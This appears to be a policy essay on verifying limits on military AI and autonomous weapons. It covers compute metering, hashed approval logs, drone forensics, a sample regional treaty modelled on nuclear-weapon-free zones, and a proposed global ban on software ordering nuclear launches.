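Checking work by its energy use is difficult because the energy for each operation varies. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work on a machine that could do 200, and each unit might honestly take anything from 1.0 to 1.5 joules. The inspector has to accept a total of 150 joules. A cheating operator who does the declared work with 100 joules has 50 left for hidden work. If that work takes 0.8 joules a unit, 50 joules is enough for 62.5 units, nearly a third of the machine's capacity.

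*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. A more realistic method of cheating could still hide at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepted other restrictions, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9 per cent. That is still more than ten times the measurement error that the IAEA expects at a plutonium fuel plant.

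Unless inspectors used computers that both sides trusted, rerunning the work would expose the model, its code and its data, which companies and armies guard closely. Even power readings can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical signals to reconstruct a model's design and internal values.

A treaty could use these methods to limit the computing used to train a military model. They would do little about a civilian model that an army later puts to military use, as American forces reportedly did with Claude, because training it would have broken no rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and running a model may become too alike to tell apart, since developers increasingly improve results by spending more computing on each answer.

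### Weapon hardware and control links

Inspectors could easily check a ban on all armed drones, because bomb bays, guns and missile mounts are visible from outside. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries have armed drones.

If a ban covers only autonomous attacks, inspectors have to rely on indirect signs. Kallenborn suggests that a drone with no means of receiving commands was very probably autonomous, and that one without a specialised AI chip very probably was not. Most drones will have both a receiver and such a chip, so these signs will prove little. A state could cheat simply by leaving a working radio on board and not using it. Inspecting the radio closely might also show an enemy how to jam it.

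*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests building a tamper-resistant processor into a weapon to prove that the weapon needs a person's approval. The paper calls the idea speculative and leaves open how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. Without a way to prevent that swap, a country that had honestly passed every peacetime inspection could drop the approval requirement within days.

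### Test records

Armies test weapons before buying them, and an inspector could ask for the results or watch a trial. The inspector might cut a drone's radio link during the trial to see whether it still attacks. But an army that wanted to cheat could present one version of the software for testing and install another in the field.

Test records are also among the most sensitive records an army keeps, because they show when a weapon fails. An enemy who learned that a drone mistakes tractors for tanks in fog could use tractors as decoys on foggy days.

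Checks on military AI may be more useful to buyers than to treaty inspectors. The Future Society, a policy group, points out that African governments often cannot check the software in weapons they import, and recommends purchase conditions backed by regional testing. A buyer can refuse to pay, which gives it more leverage over a manufacturer than an inspector would have over a foreign army.

### Logs of human decisions

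ICRAC (2018), a committee of academics concerned about military robots, called proving the absence of an autonomous option in software "virtually impossible". It wanted tamper-proof records that could show, after an attack, that a person had been in control. Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud first proposed this approach in 2013, and Altmann's 2024 article describes how it would work:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The drone separately records when it fired.
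2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The station sends its code to the drone, which stores it as evidence that the two were in contact.
4. A treaty organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for some of the original records, at random or because of a complaint, and checks that they still produce the same codes.

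This protects secrets well during the fighting because inspectors hold only the codes, but the records they see later would still reveal tactics and the quality of the drone's cameras. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armies already record remote attacks, though he acknowledges that the system still needs development and testing.

A hash proves that nobody has changed a file since the hash was made, but not that the file was true in the first place. An army could stage the video or leave an attack out of the system, and better engineering cannot fully prevent this.

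A genuine log may also record very poor human control. It can show that someone pressed a button, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood what they were approving. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments in Geneva to keep a paragraph in their draft text requiring human judgement and oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was old data in Maven, the American targeting platform, which still listed the school as a military site. A log of the strike might still show that a person approved every step.

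### Investigation after an attack

Investigators can also work without the attacker's help. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for hundreds of drones adapting to events together. Wreckage may contain flight data, images and code, although advanced military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Attackers sometimes leave a drone's software readable. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. Such software can show what the drone could recognise. It doesn't by itself prove that no operator was flying it, since the V2U drone carries the same kind of computer and can fly with or without an operator. The investigators were also from the country under attack, so a treaty body would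 want to examine the wreckage for itself before accepting their finding.

### One drone, its code and its logs

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every strike. An army gives an inspector a drone that drops small bombs and returns to base, along with the drone's code and a month of logs made under Altmann's scheme.

The inspector starts by counting the bombs because they are easier to count than decisions. The stores issued twelve for this drone and took two back, which leaves ten to explain. The logs cover nine of those. The tenth may have fallen off or failed to explode, but the army has to account for it.

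In six of the nine logged strikes, the codes match and approval came between five and forty seconds before the bomb dropped. In another, the bomb dropped two seconds before approval, which is a breach unless the clocks were out of sync. The last two approvals came within a second of each other, for targets 300 metres apart. Someone may have pressed the button twice, but could hardly have considered each target separately in that time. Whether those two strikes were lawful depends on what the treaty means by approval.

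The code contains a mode that attacks without human approval, but this proves only that the drone could have attacked that way. The inspector needs to know which program was running during each strike. The drone could store a hash of its software whenever it released a bomb, but this would help only if a separate, sealed device made the record. A program on the drone's main computer could be written to record a false hash.

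The inspector can therefore report one probable breach, one missing record and two doubtful approvals. The other six strikes are consistent with the rule, but the logs do not prove that anyone made a real decision. If the drone had destroyed itself in its only attack, all the evidence would have come from the army's control station.

### Treaties with little verification

Supporters of a treaty can reply that many arms control agreements have little or no checking. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. This shows that governments will sign agreements without oversight, but not that they obey them.

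The most worrying example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Other members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

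The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value, although it did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly violating it. Almost every country has joined, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. A government that wants to violate the treaty has to hide the work from its own public and from many of its scientists, some of whom may defect, as senior Soviet ones did.

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines also has no standing inspectorate, but it has a better record. Members report on their stocks each year, and campaigners publish their own findings. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. Better inspections would not have kept them in, since they were worried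 about a country outside the treaty.

Outsiders can monitor the landmine ban fairly well because mines stay in the ground and injure people, and specialists can often identify the type. A strike chosen by software may leave the same crater as one chosen by a person. In this respect, a ban on autonomous weapons would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because the forbidden activity looks like permitted work. It would also share the landmine ban's political problem, since frightened governments may decide they need the weapon.

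How much this matters depends on how badly a hidden violation would harm the other members. A Caribbean state would lose little if a neighbour secretly changed the software in a few drones. India and Pakistan would have much more to fear from each other, and neither could safely rely on a treaty under which such a change could go undetected for a year.

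## A regional military AI treaty built from the same parts

Negotiators could assemble a regional treaty on autonomous weapons largely from clauses in the zone treaties. The nine articles below show how it might look. No government has proposed them, and real ones would be much longer.

### The ban and its area

> **Article 1.** No member shall develop, make, acquire, possess or use an autonomous weapon system designed or used to attack people, or let anyone else do so on its territory. Members shall use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature.

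The first sentence copies Article 1 of Tlatelolco. The region could borrow the definition that experts in Geneva agreed on in September 2026. This would save a lot of work, since the experts needed thirty days of formal meetings over three years, as their chairman told diplomats according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the description of its targets beforehand. For example, a drone would still count as autonomous if an officer told it to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley, because the officer described the targets but did not choose them.

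Both limits in Article 1 come from the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that selects people as targets would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Tanks, radars and warships are safer targets because they remain military objects, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

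The limits also let members keep automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. *Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025) cites a 2018 count of more than thirty countries with supervised autonomous weapons that react faster than people can. A total ban would require many navies to give up their last defence against these missiles.

Nuclear-weapon-free zones ban a physical object, and that approach does not carry over to military AI. A nuclear explosive can be identified by taking it apart, but the same drone would be lawful or unlawful depending on whether its target library contained images of tanks or human shapes.

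> **Article 2.** The zone consists of the members' land, internal waters and territorial sea, and the airspace above them. A weapon is in the zone if the part that strikes the target is there.

Article 2 copies the narrow boundary of Pelindaba, because the wider one in the Bangkok treaty has helped keep every nuclear power from signing. Its second sentence is new, and is needed because a warhead is in one place, while a drone's explosive, camera and targeting program could be in three countries. A drone over a member's capital would count even if a server abroad was choosing its targets, but a data centre inside the zone that chose targets for a war on another continent would not. A stricter rule could cover the data centre, but the host government would then have to know what every foreign customer was computing.

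### Foreign forces and suppliers

> **Article 3.** No member shall let foreign forces station banned weapons on its territory or operate them from it. Each member decides whether to admit visiting ships and aircraft. Banned weapons present at a base for more than thirty days in a year count as stationed there, even if the individual aircraft change.

The article copies Rarotonga's rules on stationing and visits and adds a time limit, which Rarotonga lacks. A government with a close military ally might refuse to sign because of that limit. The article also has a gap that the nuclear treaties don't. A nuclear bomb has to be physically brought in, but a visiting drone could land as a lawful weapon and become an unlawful one when a technician loads another program.

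> **Article 4.** Outside states may join two protocols. In Protocol A they promise not to use banned weapons against members or keep them in the zone. In Protocol B they promise not to supply banned weapons, or updates that create them, to anyone in the zone, and to stop companies under their jurisdiction from doing so.

Protocol A copies Tlatelolco's Protocol II but gives members much less protection. Protocol II's promise not to use nuclear weapons rules out the worst attack a country could suffer. An outside power that joined Protocol A could still bomb a member with piloted aircraft or remotely controlled drones, and the people bombed might not be able to tell such an attack from a prohibited one.

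Protocol B would probably be more useful. The most similar existing rule is the Central Asian ban on supplying nuclear material to countries without an IAEA Additional Protocol, although that binds the zone's members rather than outsiders. Protocol B would need signatures from many exporters, not just five nuclear powers.

Some of them would sign with conditions. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said during the Geneva talks that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing laws of war. A similar declaration would remove most of Protocol A's content. ASEAN refused conditions on its nuclear protocol, which still has no signatures, so the region might do better to accept conditions on Protocol A and refuse them only on Protocol B.

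### Joining and leaving

> **Article 5.** The treaty takes effect once every state in the region has ratified it. Any state may waive this condition for itself. A ratification without a waiver lapses after five years.

This is Tlatelolco's Article 29 with two changes. The first is a five-year limit, which gives a cautious government time to watch its neighbours but would prevent a repeat of Brazil's twenty-six years of having ratified a treaty without being bound by it. The second is dropping the condition that every power with the weapon must join a protocol. In 1967 everyone knew which five countries had nuclear weapons, but there could be no reliable list for autonomous weapons, so nobody could tell when the condition was met.

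The waiver would be riskier than it was for Mexico, whose neighbours would have needed many years to build a bomb. If a government gave up autonomous weapons today, its neighbour might buy some within months. The first waivers would therefore probably come from Caribbean islands and from Costa Rica, which has no army, rather than from states with disputed land borders.

> **Article 6.** A member may leave by giving twelve months' notice and stating its reasons. If it is at war when the notice period ends, the treaty binds it until the war is over.

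The twelve-month notice period comes from Pelindaba and the wartime rule from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Rarotonga's stricter rule, which permits withdrawal only after another member's breach, would fit badly because the most likely reason to leave is a threat from outside the region. Twelve months is a useful warning when the departing state still has to build an enrichment plant, but an army could write and test its software during the notice period and load it the day after the period ends.

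### Reports, complaints and the agency

> **Article 7.** Each member shall report every year on its armed drones and other uncrewed weapons, their suppliers, the software version it has approved, and every update that affects how the weapons choose or attack targets.

Tlatelolco's Article 14 requires only a statement that nothing forbidden has happened, which is enough for a nuclear zone because IAEA inspectors separately measure the uranium. Nobody does the same for software, so reports under a military AI treaty would have to contain more. The treaty would also need Tlatelolco's rule that recipients may not pass the information on without consent, since a list of software versions would help an enemy who knew the flaws in one of them. A small island state could complete the report in an hour, but a large army fighting insurgents would probably send it late and leave things out.

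> **Article 8.** A member that suspects another of a breach may ask it to explain within thirty days. From the day of the request, the accused member shall preserve the relevant software and attack records. The council may then send inspectors. The governments in dispute shall not vote.

The deadline comes from the African treaty and the voting rule from the Southeast Asian one. The duty to preserve records is new. It is needed because an army can wipe a drone's memory in minutes, while traces of enriched uranium can stay in a building for years. Inspectors might notice a gap in the records, but they could not recover the deleted data.

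Under Article 11 of Tlatelolco, in OPANAL's text, the secretary-general sets procedures for circulating information of interest from non-governmental sources. This minor provision would become more important in a military AI treaty, because survivors, hospital staff and local reporters are the first to know about a drone attack, while a secret enrichment plant is mostly a matter for governments and their intelligence services.

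> **Article 9.** A secretariat and a council of five members oversee the treaty. Members may change the technical definition of a banned weapon by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them after 180 days.

The structure comes from OPANAL, but the voting rule replaces Tlatelolco's amendment process, in which amendments take effect one state at a time. Unlike Tlatelolco's definition of a nuclear weapon, which has not changed since 1967, the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon changed between December 2025 and September 2026. If only half the region accepted a new definition, the same drone could be legal in one country and illegal in the next. However, many parliaments would dislike being bound by a vote their government had lost, and some would refuse to ratify the treaty for that reason.

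### A foreign base

Suppose a member leases an airfield to an outside power that has joined neither protocol. The power keeps twenty armed drones there all year. One night, some of the drones kill eleven people on a boat 200 nautical miles offshore, and a neighbouring member, whose citizens were aboard, asks the host for an explanation.

The boat was far outside the zone, but the location of the attack does not matter because Article 3 forbids operating banned weapons from a member's territory. The host also cannot argue that the drones were visiting. The only dispute is whether the drones were banned weapons, meaning whether they selected people as targets by themselves.

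The host can produce records of its air traffic and of fuel deliveries to the base. It does not have the software, the video or the record of who approved the strike, because those belong to the outside power. The outside power replies that an officer approved every target. If the council sends inspectors, they can reach the airfield fence and perhaps the runway, but they can enter the hangars only if the outside power agrees. The inspectors would probably report that they could not establish a breach.

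The host had more leverage before it signed the lease. It could have demanded a written assurance that a person would choose every target, a sealed recorder on each drone, and the right to end the lease if the outside power refused an inspection. Article 3 would give a small government a reason to make such demands without seeming to accuse the outside power. Bargaining is much harder once a base is in place, as Mauritius's effort to recover Diego Garcia shows.

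The outside power could also leave the airfield and fly the same drones from a ship fifteen miles offshore. The territorial sea ends at twelve miles, so the treaty would not cover the ship.

### A software update

Suppose a member buys sixty drones that can find vehicles and people but cannot strike until an operator approves. Government lawyers review and clear the software. Eighteen months later, the manufacturer sends an update under the maintenance contract, and the army installs it in an afternoon. If jamming cuts the radio link, the new version lets a drone finish its attack on whatever it was following, including a group of people.

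The member has now acquired sixty banned weapons, even though nothing new was delivered. It would be in breach even if it left the new function switched off, because Article 1 covers weapons designed to attack people as well as weapons used to do so. That may seem harsh if the government had not read the manufacturer's notes, so a sensible treaty would allow, say, sixty days to remove the function and report it.

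The GGE on LAWS draft has a provision on updates, but it would not settle this case. It calls for states to review whether an autonomous weapon still complies with the laws of war after changes with "a significant impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The provision applies to weapons that were already autonomous. Another provision covers systems that change their own mission through machine learning, but here people at the factory made the change.

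Protocol B would help if the manufacturer's government had joined it. Otherwise the member would have to rely on its contract. SIPRI similarly says, in an event note published by UNODA, that procurement is when armies specify how people and machines will interact and when they carry out legal reviews. A buyer could require advance notice of any change to targeting and hold the digital key that approves new software, so that the drones would reject any version its own reviewers had not signed.

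Few small states employ people who could do that review. Afina found that uneven access to technical expertise affects which kinds of regulation governments consider possible. A regional agency could hire six reviewers to serve all its member states, and this may be a better reason to have an agency than anything it could do about complaints.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Most zone members never had nuclear weapons, and the few that did got rid of them before a zone treaty bound them. Military AI, by contrast, is already widespread. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Bin Nasser's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Regional Security* says that some Middle Eastern governments have declared that they have military AI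 or will develop it.

How damaging this is depends on the region and on how much the treaty bans. A treaty against all military AI would fail almost anywhere. But most Caribbean governments might still have nothing to give up under a treaty against autonomous weapons that attack people, which is roughly the position Latin American governments were in with nuclear weapons in 1963.

Autonomous weapons also inspire far less horror than nuclear ones. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm in war, according to the United Nations transcript. That argument has some support, since even a UN General Assembly resolution that warns about autonomous weapons recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. A government that broke a military AI treaty could therefore defend itself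 more easily than one that broke a nuclear treaty, for example by saying it had bought a more accurate drone.

Taboos can grow, and treaties can help. American planners in the 1950s treated nuclear weapons as a normal part of war, and the taboo on using them developed later. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, though armies also had little need for them. Autonomous drones are already proving useful, so a taboo on them would have to grow against the interests of the armies that own them.

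Armed groups are a harder problem. No such group has ever had a nuclear weapon, so the zone treaties could ignore them. But armed groups can get drones, and object-recognition software is free to download. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists civil wars in Africa among the conflicts where the use of autonomous weapons is growing. A treaty can require members to make possessing autonomous weapons a crime, as Mongolia did with nuclear weapons, but laws against rifles have not stopped people from smuggling them.

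The defence an army needs against an enemy's weapon may be a different weapon, though the army might argue that it needs whatever its enemies have. Bin Nasser writes that AI systems may in principle be the fastest way to counter an AI attack. Article 1 would permit a system that shoots down hostile drones, because a drone is an object.

The role of companies also weakens the comparison. A government that joined Protocol B could license its drone makers, much as governments license exports of reactor parts. It could not do the same for a firm that sells image recognition to farmers and does not know that a customer has built it into a weapon. If few supplier states joined, the treaty would also encourage companies to move their sales to countries outside it.

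### Reasons to go ahead anyway

A weapon is easiest to give up before anyone has it. Tlatelolco's preamble describes the region's freedom from nuclear weapons as a "privileged situation" that its governments had a duty to preserve, and warns that a bomb in any one country would start a ruinous arms race. Autonomous weapons are likewise harder to give up once an army has officers trained to use them, a maintenance contract, and perhaps a local factory whose workers can vote against politicians who support a ban.

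*Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an Institute for Security Studies analysis published by allAfrica, cites cluster munitions as a warning. Foreign manufacturers made them, and African civilians have suffered lasting harm.

One weakness of this argument is that a government that renounces a weapon early doesn't yet know how useful the weapon will be, and a country with few soldiers might benefit most from machines that replace them. The right to leave after a year limits that risk in peacetime. The case for early renunciation therefore seems good for weapons that target people, since a small democracy has few legitimate uses for them, but it is much less clear for weapons that attack tanks.

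A common position would also give small states more weight in Geneva, where they are numerous but cannot get around the consensus rule. Løvold notes that in October 2026 Brazil, Mexico, Panama and four other countries proposed treaty talks, but their proposal contained no specific prohibitions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. A region with its own treaty would have a complete text that no delegation in Geneva could cut, and later negotiators could copy it as Africa and the Pacific copied Tlatelolco. The region still could not make the United States or Russia agree.

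### Treaties that keep weapons out of one place

Governments can make one rule for the whole world instead of covering many activities in one region. They have done this three times for places where almost nobody lives.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Twelve countries negotiated it, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and all twelve had to ratify it before it took effect. Observers from the countries that run the treaty may enter any station at any time.

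The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It permits missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, and it provides for visits to bases on the Moon but not inspections of satellites. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. Russia denied it and then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on all countries not to place such weapons there.

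The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which France never joined, bans the same weapons from the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. It does not cover submarines, where the nuclear powers wanted to put their missiles.

Like the zones, the space and seabed treaties worked where governments had little to remove. But the great powers wrote these treaties and were full members from the start. Neither treaty could take effect until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified it, whereas Tlatelolco bound Mexico before any nuclear power had joined a protocol.

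### A rule for nuclear launch

The best candidate for a single global rule on military AI is a ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons. It might read: "No party shall allow a computer program to order or authorise the use of a nuclear weapon." Chang recommends targeted prohibitions of this kind for the most dangerous uses and non-binding technical standards for the rest, because he expects great-power rivalry to block any comprehensive agreement.

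*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes uneven support for a rule on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States included such a commitment in the first version of its 2023 declaration on military AI, then removed it after its allies said the subject needed much more discussion. The text of the 2024 summit in Seoul contained similar wording, and four nuclear-armed states endorsed that text, namely France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. Pakistan's support is encouraging because Pakistan is outside the NPT and made no such commitment there.

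The sample rule is narrower than it looks. Su and colleagues want governments to go beyond keeping a "human in the loop" and agree how much control people need and which kinds of AI must stay out of nuclear systems. They also point to AI in conventional forces. If that AI helps one country find another's mobile missile launchers, the second country may fear losing them and fire early. The AI would then have made war more likely even if humans made every launch decision.

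Russia's Perimeter system is an older complication. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still have to make the final decision. The parties to a treaty would have to verify this, and Russia is unlikely to allow inspections.

Outsiders could hardly verify a ban on letting software launch nuclear missiles, since no nuclear power will open its command software to foreigners. Verification may matter less here than for battlefield weapons, because a government that secretly broke the ban would endanger itself if there were a false alarm. It would also not gain much deterrence, since an automatic response can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A leader who fears a surprise attack might still want an automatic response, so governments would have a good but imperfect incentive to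 comply.

| | Regional treaty on autonomous weapons | Global rule on AI in nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Members give up weapons they could easily buy, and pay for an agency and software reviewers | Small for most nuclear powers, none for other countries, and no agency |
| Great-power consent | Not needed to start, but needed for both protocols | Needed from the start, ideally from all nine nuclear-armed states |
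| Ease of checking | Difficult, though contracts, attack records and wreckage provide some evidence | Almost impossible from outside, but cheating brings little advantage |

The launch rule is the better choice if the nuclear powers will agree to it, because it could prevent much greater harm. But governments such as Jamaica's or Ghana's can do little to bring it about, and the rule would do nothing about armed drones in their own streets.

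Those governments could instead combine the two approaches in a regional rule for one use. It would ban police, prison staff and border guards from using autonomous weapons that attack people. The ICRC thinks such use would probably violate human rights law already, since police may use force only as a last resort. The ban would not need any outside power's consent. Judges and reporters in many countries already investigate police shootings. The ban would not apply to the armed forces, so generals would have less reason to oppose it.
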